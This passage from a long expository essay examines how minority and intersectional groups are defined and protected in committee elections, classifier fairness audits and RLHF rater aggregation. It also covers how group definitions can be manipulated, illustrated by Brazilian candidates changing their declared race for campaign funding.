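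The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, had suggested a related cap for Bosnia in an opinion that the European Court of Human Rights quoted. The law would limit how many seats in the House of Peoples each constituent people could hold. With 15 seats and a cap of five per people, Others could stand but might win nothing. A cap of four would leave them at least three seats. The Commission also suggested that no more than one member of the presidency should come from the same people or from the Others. It later pointed out that under such a rule a candidate might have to give way to someone with fewer votes. Unlike a cap on parties, a cap of this kind still needs a list of peoples and a declaration from every candidate.

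In the 100-person election, a cap on parties works only if it is very tight. Suppose the four southern-young candidates stand separately and PAV fills the seats with a cap on each bloc.

| Most seats a bloc may win | Bloc A | Bloc B | Southern-young candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A cap of three moves the free seat from bloc A to bloc B, because a second seat for 20 people adds more to the score than a first seat for five. A cap of two gives the southern-young a seat, but bloc A loses one of the three seats it can claim by its size, which leaves its 60 members with two seats, the same number as bloc B's 20.

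Giving larger parties fewer seats per vote avoids such sharp cut-offs. One version would allocate seats in proportion to the square root of each party's votes. If two parties have 64 and 36 per cent of the vote, the square roots are 8 and 6, so they would get about 57 and 43 of 100 seats. This makes some people's votes worth more than others', so anyone proposing it has to reconcile it with the principle that all votes should have equal value.

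Both methods also reward large parties for splitting up, a danger the proposal mentions. If the party with 64 per cent ran as four parties with 16 per cent each, the square roots of their shares would add up to 16, and together they would win about 73 seats. To stop this, someone would have to judge whether the four were really one group, and self-determination was supposed to avoid official decisions of that kind.

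## People who belong to two minorities at once

Organisers who want to protect both young and southern voters might check the result for each group separately. In the 100-person example, where PAV elects a1, a2, a3, a4 and b1, they would find nothing wrong. In the table below, each group is entitled to one winner for every full quota of 20 members, and a winner counts for a group if any member approves her.

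| Group | Members | Winners owed | Winners approved by someone in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 3 | 5 |
| South | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Old | 50 | 2 | 4 |
| Young | 50 | 2 | 5 |
| Southern-young | 20 | 1 | 0 |

The first four rows show marginal groups, each made up of everyone who shares one attribute, and all four pass. The southern-young are an intersectional group, whose members share two or more attributes, and they fail. The South passes because of its old voters, and the young pass because of their northern members.

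This test is lenient because one member's approval is enough. A stricter test based on average approval could make matters worse. Young voters approve 1.2 winners on average, and old voters approve four. To raise the average for the young, the organisers would replace a4 with b2, which would lift it to 1.4. Replacing a4 with d1 instead would lower the average from 1.2 to 1.1, because ten young northerners would lose a winner and only five young southerners would gain one.

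The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this problem intersectionality in 1989, writing about black women whose treatment courts missed when they considered race and sex separately. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes one of her cases, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five black women challenged a seniority system that harmed black women hired after 1970. The court would not let them sue specifically as black women, and the judge worried about how many new protected classes this might create.

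### Fairness for every combination

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tested classifiers, programs that make a yes-or-no decision about each person. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a classifier that approves all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. If the four groups are equally large, it approves half of men, half of women, half of black people and half of white people, even though it rejects every black woman.

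Their remedy is to test a very large class of groups at once. For each group they calculate

unfairness = group's share of the population × gap between the group's rate of yes decisions and the overall rate

and require the result to stay below a chosen limit for every group in the class. A second version compares false positives, the share of people wrongly given a yes among those who should have had a no.

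We can apply the first version to the election by treating "approves at least one winner" as a yes. The overall rate is 80 per cent and the rate for the southern-young is zero, so their unfairness is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. North and South each score 0.12, and old and young each score 0.10. Only the southern-young exceed a limit of 0.15.

The definition multiplies each group's score by its size because rates for small groups are unreliable. As a result, a group with 1 per cent of the population can never score above 0.01, however badly the classifier treats it. Molina and Loiseau object that this leaves tiny minorities unprotected in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022). Committee elections have a similar cut-off, since a group below the quota is not entitled to a seat. The objection is stronger in AI training, where a developer can give a small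 group a small amount of influence.

A classifier that makes mistakes cannot be fair to every possible set of people, because one of those sets is exactly the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness only for groups that a simple rule can pick out from protected attributes, such as "young and southern". Justified representation can cover every set of voters because it protects a set only if its members agree on a candidate.

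To train a classifier that meets the standard, they set up a game between two algorithms:

1. The learner chooses a classifier that makes few mistakes.
2. The auditor searches for the group with the greatest unfairness. If it is over the limit, the auditor adds a penalty for that group.
3. The learner chooses again, trading mistakes against the penalties so far, and the process repeats.

The final classifier picks at random among the learner's past classifiers. Kearns and colleagues prove that one version of the game gets close to the best possible result in a reasonable number of rounds, if both algorithms can solve their search problems perfectly.

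They tested a simpler version on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which were in the top 30 per cent for violent crime. The auditor could define groups by any weighted combination of 18 attributes, mostly about race. The results ranged from 12 per cent errors with an unfairness of 0.025 to 21 per cent errors with no unfairness that the auditor detected. The auditor used a quick approximate search, so it could have missed unfair groups. Labelling every community low-crime would give 30 per cent errors, so even the fairest classifier was of some use. Because the groups were sets of communities, the test did not measure how the classifier treated individual people.

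### Why an audit can miss a group

An auditor can easily check a short list of groups by computing a rate for each one. When the list is too long to go through, the auditor has to search it some other way. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a known problem in machine learning theory. The task is to find a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than a coin toss, if the permitted class contains one, without assuming that any rule fits the labels well.

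The two problems match because unequal treatment makes decisions predictable. In the example with race and gender, suppose we guess "yes" for black men and "no" for everyone else. We are wrong only about white women, so we are right 75 per cent of the time. When half of all decisions are yes, guessing yes only for a favoured group is right with probability 1/2 + 2 × the group's unfairness. For black men the unfairness is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which again gives 75 per cent. An auditor who finds a good predictor has therefore found a group that the classifier treats differently.

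Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple combinations of attributes, so no fast audit is guaranteed to find every mistreated group. But ordinary learning methods often do well on problems that are hard in theory, and Kearns and colleagues relied on this in their experiment.

Later work has made limited progress on the worst case. Hsu and colleagues found the first fast method with a guarantee for one family of groups, on data whose attributes follow bell curves. Each group consists of everyone whose weighted sum of attributes is above zero. On such data each group contains half the population, so the method does not reach small minorities. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) then showed that even for these groups and data, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no fast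 algorithm is guaranteed to find a group with even a small fraction of the worst unfairness. The two results seem compatible, because the earlier method works for unfairness of a fixed size and the later proof concerns unfairness that shrinks as the number of attributes grows.

A related standard called multicalibration requires a model's predicted probabilities to be accurate within every group in a large class. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, report in *MCGrad* that hundreds of models in use at the company include their method for it. They think earlier methods saw little use partly because engineers had to name the groups by hand and found that difficult. Accurate predictions about young southerners are useful, but they don't give young southerners any influence over what the model does.

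### More groups than people

The judge in the General Motors case was right that combinations multiply quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations. A group can also be defined by only some of the attributes, as "young and southern" is defined without gender. Each attribute then has three settings (yes, no or any), which makes 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups defined by at least one attribute.

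Suppose a developer has 1,000 raters. If all 1,024 full combinations of attributes were equally common, about 38 per cent of the combinations would have no rater and only about three would have five or more. Real populations are less even, which usually leaves more combinations empty. Groups defined by fewer attributes are much easier to study.

| Attributes that define the group | Number of groups | Average raters in each |
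|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 500 |
| 2 | 180 | 250 |
| 3 | 960 | 125 |
| 5 | 8,064 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |

When a group is very small, even extreme treatment can be impossible to prove. If a classifier refuses half of all applicants, it will refuse all four members of a group by chance one time in 16, which is too often to meet the usual 5 per cent standard of evidence. With five members the chance is one in 32, which meets it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates these limits for different group sizes and refusal rates. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, point out that comparing groups was attractive because averages over many people are statistically reliable, and that this advantage is lost when people are split into ever smaller groups.

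One response is to correct only the gaps between groups that chance cannot explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) trains a classifier this way, penalising it for how it treats a group only when there is enough evidence, which keeps the training from reacting to random variation. However, a small group may suffer a real disadvantage but have too few members to prove it, and the method then does not correct it. The experiments covered at most a few hundred combined groups.

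### What separate totals can reveal

When data on combined groups are too thin, organisers can sometimes work out what they need from data on the marginal groups. In the 100-person election, 30 of the 50 young voters approve a winner, and so does every northerner. If the organisers also know that 30 of the young voters are northern, they can conclude that these are the 30 who approve a winner and that none of the 20 young southerners does.

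That deduction works because the figure for the North is extreme. Suppose instead that each of the four combined groups had 25 members, and that half of each age group and half of each region approved a winner. The share of young southerners who approved a winner could then be anything from zero to 100 per cent. American courts face the same limit when they use precinct totals to estimate how each race voted.

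Molina and Loiseau identify conditions under which figures for each attribute separately are enough to work out how people with a combination of attributes fare. The attributes must be statistically independent of one another, both in the whole population and among people who received the same decision. We can then multiply the ratios for each attribute. If old people are twice as likely as young people to get a favourable decision, and northerners twice as likely as southerners, old northerners are four times as likely as young southerners. But these conditions almost never hold exactly.

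Molina and Loiseau therefore add a correction that grows as the attributes become more closely related. The resulting bound holds for all but a chosen share of comparisons between people. If that share is 10 per cent, the formula multiplies its measure of dependence by about nine. They concede that their bounds are "not very effective". The excluded comparisons could include all those involving a small group, so the bound has much the same weakness as weighting by size.

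Their other, more useful suggestion is to start with separate attributes and merge them step by step wherever the data contain enough people in each combination. For instance, age and region might become one attribute with four values, while religion stays separate. In tests on 1990 US census data, this gave better estimates than a common method that adds assumed data to groups with few records. With 2,000 records, the common method gave nearly the same answer whatever the true disparity was.

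### Do raters in combined groups agree?

The case for treating an intersectional group as a unit is stronger if its members share views that don't show up in either of the larger groups. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, looked for such views among American raters grouped by party and gender. One dataset had 2,338 comments on news channels' YouTube videos, rated for offensiveness, and the other had 5,000 social media comments, rated for toxicity. The table gives the group association index, which is above 1 when members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The filtered columns leave out the few raters whose judgments agreed least with everyone else's.

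| Group | News | News, filtered | Social media | Social media, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic men | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Democratic women | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| Republican men | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| Republican women | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Independent men | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Independent women | 1.03 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Only Republican women and independent men have figures that stay above 1 throughout. The figure for Republican men on social media nearly doubles after the filter removes 17 raters, 12 of them Republicans. Pandita and colleagues warn against treating their tests as proof of significance. On the news comments, filtering made seven results significant and seven others insignificant, about as many as chance would produce.

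Pandita and colleagues' most striking result is that Democratic women's verdicts on the news comments matched other people's barely more than chance would predict. The study compared each group's majority verdict with that of all other raters, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Democratic women scored 0.09, compared with 0.32 for all Democrats and 0.41 for all women, so looking only at the two larger groups would have missed the difference. But filtering raised the score to 0.21, and on social media it was 0.33, slightly above the score for Democrats as a whole. The low score looks more like a reason to collect more ratings than evidence of a stable difference.

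Many more people contributed to the international ratings of offensive comments that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed. Some of the combined groups differ sharply from their region as a whole.

| Raters | Agreement with one another | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinosphere (China and culturally related places) | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |
| Sinosphere, aged 30 to 50 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.41 |
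| Sinosphere, over 50 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
| Indian cultural sphere, women | 0.070 | 0.106 | 0.66 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Western Europe, aged 18 to 30 | 0.177 | 0.126 | 1.40 |

The Sinosphere as a whole has an index of 1.00, which means that its members agree with one another as much as with outsiders. Within the region, however, members of one middle-aged group agree less with one another than with outsiders, while members of an older group agree more. Both results survive a correction for multiple tests. The older group's index is high largely because its members agree unusually little with outsiders, since they agree with one another only about as much as North Americans do. Combining region with gender sometimes makes no difference. For example, North American women have an index of 1.31, the same as North America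 as a whole.

The chatbot dataset has 104 raters, so some of these combined groups are very small. The index was 1.26 for white men and 0.75 for white women, but there were only nine white men. Prabhakaran and colleagues did not test combinations of race and age for significance because some were too small, such as white millennials, with two raters.

### What each definition requires of the group

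Shared approvals protect an intersectional group only if its members agree. People who share both age and region have more circumstances in common, which may help them agree, but there are fewer of them to fill a quota. A narrower group is also not necessarily more united, as the middle-aged raters in the Sinosphere illustrate. When the members do agree, as the southern-young did on candidate f, the organisers can check the result without a list of groups, so the number of possible combinations of categories does not matter.

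Categories protect the group only if someone lists it, and even a detailed list made in good faith can fail to do so. Suppose the 20 southern-young are ten men and ten women, and the organisers sort everyone by age, region and gender. Southern-young women and southern-young men then have half a quota each, so neither can claim a seat. To preserve the claim of the 20, the organisers must also list the broader combinations, which means 26 groups instead of eight. Organisers could also choose categories deliberately to help or harm someone.

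Self-declared identity protects people who belong to two minorities only if they organise as a group of their own. An approval ballot lets a voter support one candidate for being young and another for being southern, but a separate roll or a party-list ballot usually lets her choose only one group. Suppose there is a list for the South and a list for the young, and the southern-young split evenly between them. If all the southern-old join the southern list and all the northern-young join the young list, the southern-young are outnumbered two to one on the southern list and three to one on the young list. They would do better with a list of their own, but one of them has to found it and persuade the others to leave lists that already have a chance of winning seats.

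Of the three definitions, only the one based on demographic categories can reveal a neglected combination before its members do anything. Organisers with ten attributes on record could check all 180 groups defined by two of them after a trial vote. If one of these groups had a full quota but no winner, they could ask its members what was missing from the ballot while there was still time to add it.

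## How group definitions are manipulated

People can usually change which groups can claim seats without changing anyone's mind. If groups are defined by preferences, controlling who stands for election may be enough. If they are defined by demographic categories, an official can move an age limit, and if they are self-declared, people can sign up under a different group name.

### Changing the options

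Bloc B, the 20 northern-young who approve b1 and b2, can claim one seat. Suppose whoever controls nominations replaces both candidates with b3 and b4, each approved by ten members. The 20 no longer agree on any candidate, so they have no claim. Under PAV, a fifth seat for bloc A adds 12 to the score and either new candidate adds only 10, so bloc A wins every seat. A committee of five a-candidates failed even JR on the original ballot, but it now satisfies JR, EJR and all the stricter conditions because no losing candidate has a quota of supporters.

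Changing the list of candidates can also create a claim, as it did when candidate f united the southern-young. But with approval ballots, adding a candidate cannot destroy an existing claim unless voters change which of the other candidates they approve. All 20 members of bloc B can still approve b1 however many rivals are added. An attacker who wants to destroy a claim therefore has to remove or replace candidates, so open nominations are a good defence. For instance, the organisers could let any ten voters put a name on the ballot.

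Raters usually can't propose their own answers, because a model writes the ones they compare. If all of those answers are secular and self-expressive, as most were in Zhang and colleagues' tests, traditionally minded raters can't show what they prefer, so their choices don't identify them as a group. The developer may not intend this.

### Hiding support for a popular candidate

Voters can also manipulate the result through their ballots. Suppose the original example is changed so that all 20 members of bloc B also like a1. If everyone votes honestly, PAV elects all five a-candidates with a score of 157. Replacing a5 with b1 would lower the score to 155, because bloc B's members already like one winner, a1, and a second adds less to the score.

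Now suppose five of the 20 leave a1 off their ballots. The two scores become 152 and 152.5, so b1 takes the seat from a5. Candidate a1 still wins with 75 supporters, and bloc B gets two winners it likes instead of one.

*Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (2021) calls this tactic free-riding. A voter relies on others to elect a popular candidate and makes herself look worse off than she is. Many proportional rules are vulnerable to this because they favour voters who have had few of their candidates elected so far. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026) reports Peters's proof that no rule for approval ballots can combine even minimal proportionality with immunity to manipulation. A rule that elects the candidates with the most approvals is immune, but it can leave a minority such as bloc B with no winners.

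Free-riding is risky for voters who know little about the other ballots. If too many of a1's supporters free-ride because they assume she is safe, she may lose. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) therefore defines free-riding without assuming that the voter benefits. The 2026 paper measures a rule's resistance by how many other ballots a voter must know to manipulate the result safely. Organisers can make safe manipulation harder by not publishing running totals.

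False voters are a more serious threat than false ballots. Suppose someone opens 25 fake accounts in an online election and uses them all to approve candidate g. There are now 125 voters and the quota is 25, so the fake accounts can claim a seat. Bloc B's 20 members fall short of the new quota, and bloc A can claim two seats instead of three. None of the fairness conditions can prevent this, because they apply to whatever list of voters is used. The organisers have to check that each account belongs to a different person, but they don't need to ask about anyone's age or race.

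### A limit on what lying raters can gain

A group can lie about its preferences to make a model more likely to give its favourite answer. Standard RLHF encourages this because if 50.1 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, the model may learn to give that answer every time. A few false comparisons near a tie can therefore reverse the model's behaviour completely.

Kim and colleagues, who group people by their favourite answer, propose an axiom that limits the damage. However a group misreports its rankings, the probability of its favourite must not exceed

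γ₁ × the group's true share + γ₂,

where γ₁ is positive and the two numbers add up to 1. A group can then be certain of getting its favourite only if it includes everyone. For the method described earlier, which sets probabilities from each answer's worst result against a rival, both numbers are 1/2. A group with 20 per cent of the population could therefore never push its favourite above 60 per cent.

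That limit is loose, but they also prove a tighter one. If w is the group's share and u is the worst result its favourite can get when everyone is honest, the probability cannot exceed u/(u + 1 − w). In the earlier example, half of the population ranked three answers x, y, z; 30 per cent ranked them y, z, x; and 20 per cent ranked them z, y, x. Suppose the last group pretends to like y least.

| Answer | Share who rank it first | Probability if all are honest | Probability after the z group lies |
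|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| y | 30% | 42% | 30% |
| z | 20% | 17% | 20% |

The lie cuts y's worst result from 50 to 30 per cent, which leaves more probability for the other two answers. The z group's favourite rises to 20 per cent, exactly the limit given by the formula 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8). In this case the lie happens to make the outcome perfectly proportional. The liars may not like the outcome, because their least favourite answer gains eight percentage points and their second choice loses 12. The axiom ignores these changes because it counts only a group's favourite.

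In the film data, a group that misreported gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model that no rival can beat on average. Under Kim and colleagues' method, the gain was below 0.1 points at one intermediate setting.

An even safer method would pick a rater at random each time and give her favourite answer. Each answer would then appear in proportion to the number of raters who favour it, and no group could gain by lying. But the developer would have to know each rater's favourite, which anonymous comparisons do not reveal. Neither method stops someone from posing as many raters, which makes a group look larger than it is.

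### Choosing the number of clusters

Some developers find preference groups by running a clustering algorithm on people's ratings. With many of these algorithms, the developer must choose the number of clusters, and that choice can determine who counts as a minority.

Suppose 100 raters differ in how cautious they want a chatbot's medical advice to be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Thirty are at 0, 30 at 1, 20 at 4 and 20 at 10. K-means, a common clustering method, groups people to minimize the sum of squared distances between each person and their cluster's average. The table shows how much influence each set of people gets if every cluster has equal weight.

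| Number of clusters | Clusters | The 60 people at 0 or 1 | The 20 people at 4 | The 20 people at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1 and 4 together; 10 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 and 1 together; 4; 10 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0; 1; 4; 10 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Everyone's opinions are the same in every row, but the most cautious raters do best with two clusters, the moderate raters with three and the least cautious with four.

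Weighting clusters by size removes most, but not all, of this advantage. With two clusters and five seats, the cluster of 80 people gets four seats. If it fills them by majority vote, the 60 people at 0 or 1 can take all four, and the 20 people at 4 get none. With three clusters, those 20 get their own seat.

Researchers have some discretion over the number of clusters even when they act in good faith. Mohammadi and colleagues, for example, chose three clusters over two for the Spanish tweets. A developer can reduce suspicion by committing to a method before seeing the ratings and by reporting whether the result changes with one more or one fewer cluster.

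### Moving the line between categories

Demographic groups do not depend on how people vote, so an attacker has to change the categories. Suppose the organisers sort the 100 people into four groups by age and region, and give each group one seat for every full quota of 20 people. All four groups qualify, but the young southerners have exactly 20 members. If the organisers then lower the age limit slightly, so that one young southerner counts as old, the remaining 19 fall short of a quota and lose their claim to a seat.

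Rounding down causes most of the harm here. The largest remainder method would protect the southern-young group if the two northern groups stayed the same size.

| Group | Members | Quotas | Seats for full quotas | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern-old | 30 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Northern-young | 30 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Southern-old | 21 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Southern-young | 19 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

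Two seats are left, and young southerners get the first because they have the largest remainder. They would keep it as long as at least 11 of them stayed below the age limit. Weighting raters is even safer, because young southerners' target share would fall only from 20 to 19 per cent.

Manipulation through the choice of attributes is harder to guard against. An organiser could remove young southerners' claim to representation by leaving out region or adding gender, and could present adding gender as a gain in precision. In American elections, a mapmaker who draws districts by race influences representation in much the same way, by choosing which attribute defines a group.

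A body with no stake in the result can limit manipulation by choosing the attributes and age limits before anyone knows how many people fall into each group. The organisers can also test how much the result depends on a single cutoff. If moving the age limit by a year would make a group lose its seat, they have good reason to treat the group as a borderline case instead of applying the rule mechanically.

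### Registering as several groups, or as somebody else

Self-declared groups can choose how to divide themselves. Suppose every group with at least 15 registered members gets one delegate on a council. Bloc A, bloc B and the southern-young each register and get one delegate. If bloc A instead registers as four groups of 15, it gets four of the six delegates. If the council had only five seats, the organisers could not give all six groups the delegate they were promised.

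Proportional seats remove this incentive. Under the D'Hondt method, bloc A won three of five seats with a single list. If it split into four lists of 15 votes each, it would still win three, because the lists with 20 votes would each win one seat first, leaving three for A's lists.

But a proportional rule does not stop outsiders from joining a group. Suppose the southern-young have their own register and elect their delegate by simple plurality. If their 20 votes split evenly among four candidates, six members of bloc A can choose the delegate by registering as southern-young and backing the same candidate. Bloc A's own list falls to 54 members and the southern-young list rises to 26, but under D'Hondt bloc A still wins three seats and the southern-young list wins one.

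The organisers could check birth certificates and addresses to prevent false declarations, but that would turn the self-declared group into a demographic one. Many countries have no comparable document for race or ethnicity, so a false declaration of either is difficult to prove there.

### Brazilian candidates who changed their declared race

Brazil has the best data on what happens when candidates' declared race affects campaign funding. Since 2014, candidates have had to declare themselves white, brown, Black, yellow or Indigenous. At first, the answers were used only for statistics. In September 2020, two months before local elections, the top electoral court ruled that parties must divide public campaign money between white and non-white candidates in proportion to their numbers.

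CNN (2021) found that one in four candidates who had run before changed their declared race in Brazil's 2020 elections. *Thousands of Brazilians who won elections as Black candidates in 2020* (2021), a political scientist's analysis in The Conversation, found that 4,580 of the 28,764 winners who declared themselves Black or brown had declared another race in 2016, nearly always white.

CNN's figure includes changes in every direction, and the count of winners leaves out those who moved towards white, so these figures are weaker evidence of large-scale fraud than they seem. In a report for the electoral court, *Análise da distribuição de candidaturas, vagas de eleitos e recursos de financiamento*, Eirado, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) matched candidates across elections by their tax numbers. The table adds up their figures for the three largest categories.

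| Change in declared race | Local elections, 2016 to 2020 | General elections, 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| White to brown or Black | 17,884 | 583 |
| Brown or Black to white | 14,913 | 392 |
| Between brown and Black | 10,554 | 309 |
| All repeat candidates | 173,437 | 6,408 |

Funding can explain only the changes in the first row. Brown and Black candidates both qualified for the reserved money, so switching between those categories brought them no extra money, and switching to white could only lose them money. These two kinds of change made up 59 per cent of the changes shown for 2016 to 2020.

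Candidates also switched in both directions at similar rates. About 20 per cent of white candidates switched to brown or Black, and 18 per cent of brown or Black candidates switched to white. If white candidates had switched at the 18 per cent rate, about 1,900 fewer would have done so. That figure isn't a reliable count of opportunists, because the money may also have discouraged people from switching to white.

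An analysis by the German broadcaster DW, in Último Segundo's *Um em cada 6 candidatos veteranos muda autodeclaração racial* (2026), covers elections before and after the funding rule. In 2018, before the rule, 3,238 candidates had changed their declared race since an earlier election. In 2022, after it, 3,640 had. In both years, more candidates left the white category than joined it. Many candidates were therefore changing their declared race before they could profit from it, and the number rose only modestly afterwards.

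Some candidates who changed their declared race told CNN that they or their campaign staff had made a mistake. Moema Gramacho, a mayor who changed her declaration from mixed-race to Black in 2020, said she wanted to recover her identity. João Victor Santos, a political scientist quoted in Gazeta's *19 candidatos mudaram a declaração de cor e raça no ES* (2026), mentions party error, bad faith and candidates' uncertainty about their race as possible reasons. He says some parties rush the paperwork and enter all their candidates as brown.

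A small number of false declarations can still do considerable harm, because parties concentrate their money on a few candidates. In 2024 Brazil's Congress replaced the proportional rule with a requirement that parties spend at least 30 per cent of their campaign funds on Black and brown candidates. A party with 10 million reais must therefore spend at least 3 million on these candidates. If a favoured candidate with a budget of 1 million changes her declared race from white to brown, her budget counts towards the 3 million, and the party can spend 1 million less on its other Black and brown candidates.

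Public funding gives parties a second incentive, because from 2022 to 2030 votes for women and for Black or brown candidates count double when the state divides the money among parties. A man with 50,000 votes can therefore bring in as much as one with 100,000 by changing his declared race to Black or brown. The change brings in no extra money for a woman, since her votes already count double.

DW found that 2,136 of the 13,700 repeat candidates in 2026 had declared a different race before. The most common change was still from white to brown, with 828 cases, compared with 596 from brown to white. According to Último Segundo's *Candidaturas negras se aproximam de perfil racial do país* (2026), white candidates changed their declared race to brown at almost the same rate on the right, in the centre and on the left (between 11.2 and 11.7 per cent).

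### Panels that check a declaration

Brazil's electoral court (TSE) now compares each candidate's declared race with older records. Under *Resolução nº 23.754* (2026), a candidate who declares herself Black, brown or Indigenous must confirm this if it differs from the electoral register or an earlier candidacy. If she or her party admits a mistake, or neither replies, the court restores the old entry and she cannot receive the money reserved for these groups. The court also informs the electoral prosecutors, and civil society groups can ask for the names.

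Asking candidates to confirm a change in their declared race is an easy way to catch clerical errors, but someone who is lying can confirm the lie. The check also misses anyone who has made the same false declaration from the start. A changed declaration does not prove fraud either, as Correio do Estado's *Quinze candidatos de MS mudam declaração de cor ou raça desde 2022* (2026) points out.

A verification panel goes further by judging the declaration itself. The electoral lawyer Sérgio Pessoa explains the procedure in Diario de Pernambuco's *Das oito candidaturas registradas, apenas três candidatos ao governo de PE* (2026). No panel examines candidates when they register, but rival parties, prosecutors or members of the public can challenge a declaration. A panel of specialists in human rights and racial equality then considers the candidate's skin colour, hair and facial features, but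 not her ancestry. If prosecutors prove fraud after an election, the winner can lose her seat and have to repay the money.

The main argument for having panels judge candidates by appearance is that it fits the purpose of the policy. If discrimination depends on how other people see someone, having a Black grandparent does not show that a candidate has suffered it. The same applies if the aim is to bring a group's experience into parliament, as Mansbridge and Phillips propose, because a candidate whom everyone has always treated as white may know little about that experience. Panels may also deter false claims by people who would otherwise expect no check.

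Outside observers often disagree with candidates about their race. Jornal de Brasília's *Um em cada três candidatos à Câmara se declara preto ou pardo* (2026) reports that researchers classified as white 1,331 candidates who had declared themselves Black or brown. A thesis by Almeida compared self-declaration with outside classification for candidates to the lower house in 2014, 2018 and 2022. The two methods showed considerable agreement, but outside observers classified more candidates as white.

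Such gaps show disagreement, but not necessarily dishonesty. Brown is a broad category with no clear boundary, and when a panel and a candidate disagree, the panel has no better access to the truth. Panels also give officials back the power that self-declaration was meant to take from them.

Even an accurate panel would reject many honest candidates if it examined everyone. Suppose 1,000 candidates declare themselves brown and 50 of them are lying. A panel that judges nine out of ten people correctly would reject 45 of the liars, but also 95 of the 950 honest candidates, so about two-thirds of the people it rejected would be honest. If it examined only 100 candidates who had attracted complaints, and 40 of those were lying, it would reject 36 liars and six honest candidates.

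This favours Brazil's practice of waiting for a complaint, provided rivals do not use complaints to harass one another. The 2026 resolution also lets parties set up their own panels to check candidates before registration. These panels are a weaker safeguard because a party can gain from the declarations it is supposed to check. An independent panel that decides only who may receive reserved money seems defensible, since it would not need to rule on what a candidate may call herself.

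### Protecting every possible group

A more general defence is to stop listing groups and protect every set of voters large enough to claim representation. JR and EJR do this for voters who approve the same candidates. Moving the age limit doesn't change bloc B's claim, because its 20 ballots stay the same. Bloc A also gains nothing by registering as four groups, because PAV counts the same 60 ballots either way.

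Ko, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *All Politics is Local*, apply this idea to electoral districts. They treat each voter as red or blue and call her unhappy if the other colour wins her district. A map fails their test if unhappy voters of one colour could form a majority in another connected district of the right size. Those voters have a justified complaint, because a sensible district could have given them a representative. In Justice Kagan's example of a circular district cut into six slices, the old circle would be such a district. The test is based on how its residents vote, so nobody has to show that race rather than party explains the map.

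Ko and colleagues prove that checking every possible district is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. They therefore generate a large collection of plausible maps and test each district in it as a possible complaint. Finding a complaint shows that the map is unfair by their definition, but finding none shows only that it is probably fair. On real American election data, they found maps with few or no complaints that were about as compact as others and only slightly less competitive.

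Quinn and Duchin's objection to worst-case measures matters less here, because a guarantee against tampering has to hold for groups that nobody thought to name. But JR protects against only some kinds of tampering. It still depends on the list of candidates, as the loss of b1 and b2 showed for bloc B, and on a list of voters without fake accounts. It also leaves the free seat open to influence, since no group has a claim on it.

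Ko and colleagues' test has a similar gap, because it leaves out voters who are too scattered to form a majority anywhere. No guarantee based on shared approvals gives young southern voters a seat on the original ballot. They need a demographic category or a register of self-declared identities to get one, even though someone could move the category's age limit or sign up to the register under a false identity.

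## Using two definitions at once

Organisers can protect voters who agree with one another and also protect a named group, such as young southerners. For the named group, they can use a diversity constraint, which sets a minimum number of winners who belong to the group, or a representation constraint, which sets a minimum number of winners whom the group's voters support.

Suppose candidate a5 is southern and young. The committee a1, a2, a3, a5, b1 then meets a diversity constraint of one young southerner. It also satisfies EJR, because bloc A has four winners and bloc B has one. But none of the 20 young southern voters approves any of its members. Conversely, if all the d-candidates are old northerners, the committee a1, a2, a3, b1, d1 includes someone whom five young southerners support, but it has no young southern member.

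### Quotas for the winners alone

*Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) deals only with who wins. Its example is a small research meeting on AI and economics. Inviting the people with the most influential papers would probably fill the room with AI professors. The organisers could instead require that at least 30 per cent of the guests be junior and at least 40 per cent be women, and then invite the strongest group that qualifies. Bredereck and colleagues call the resulting loss in quality the price of diversity.

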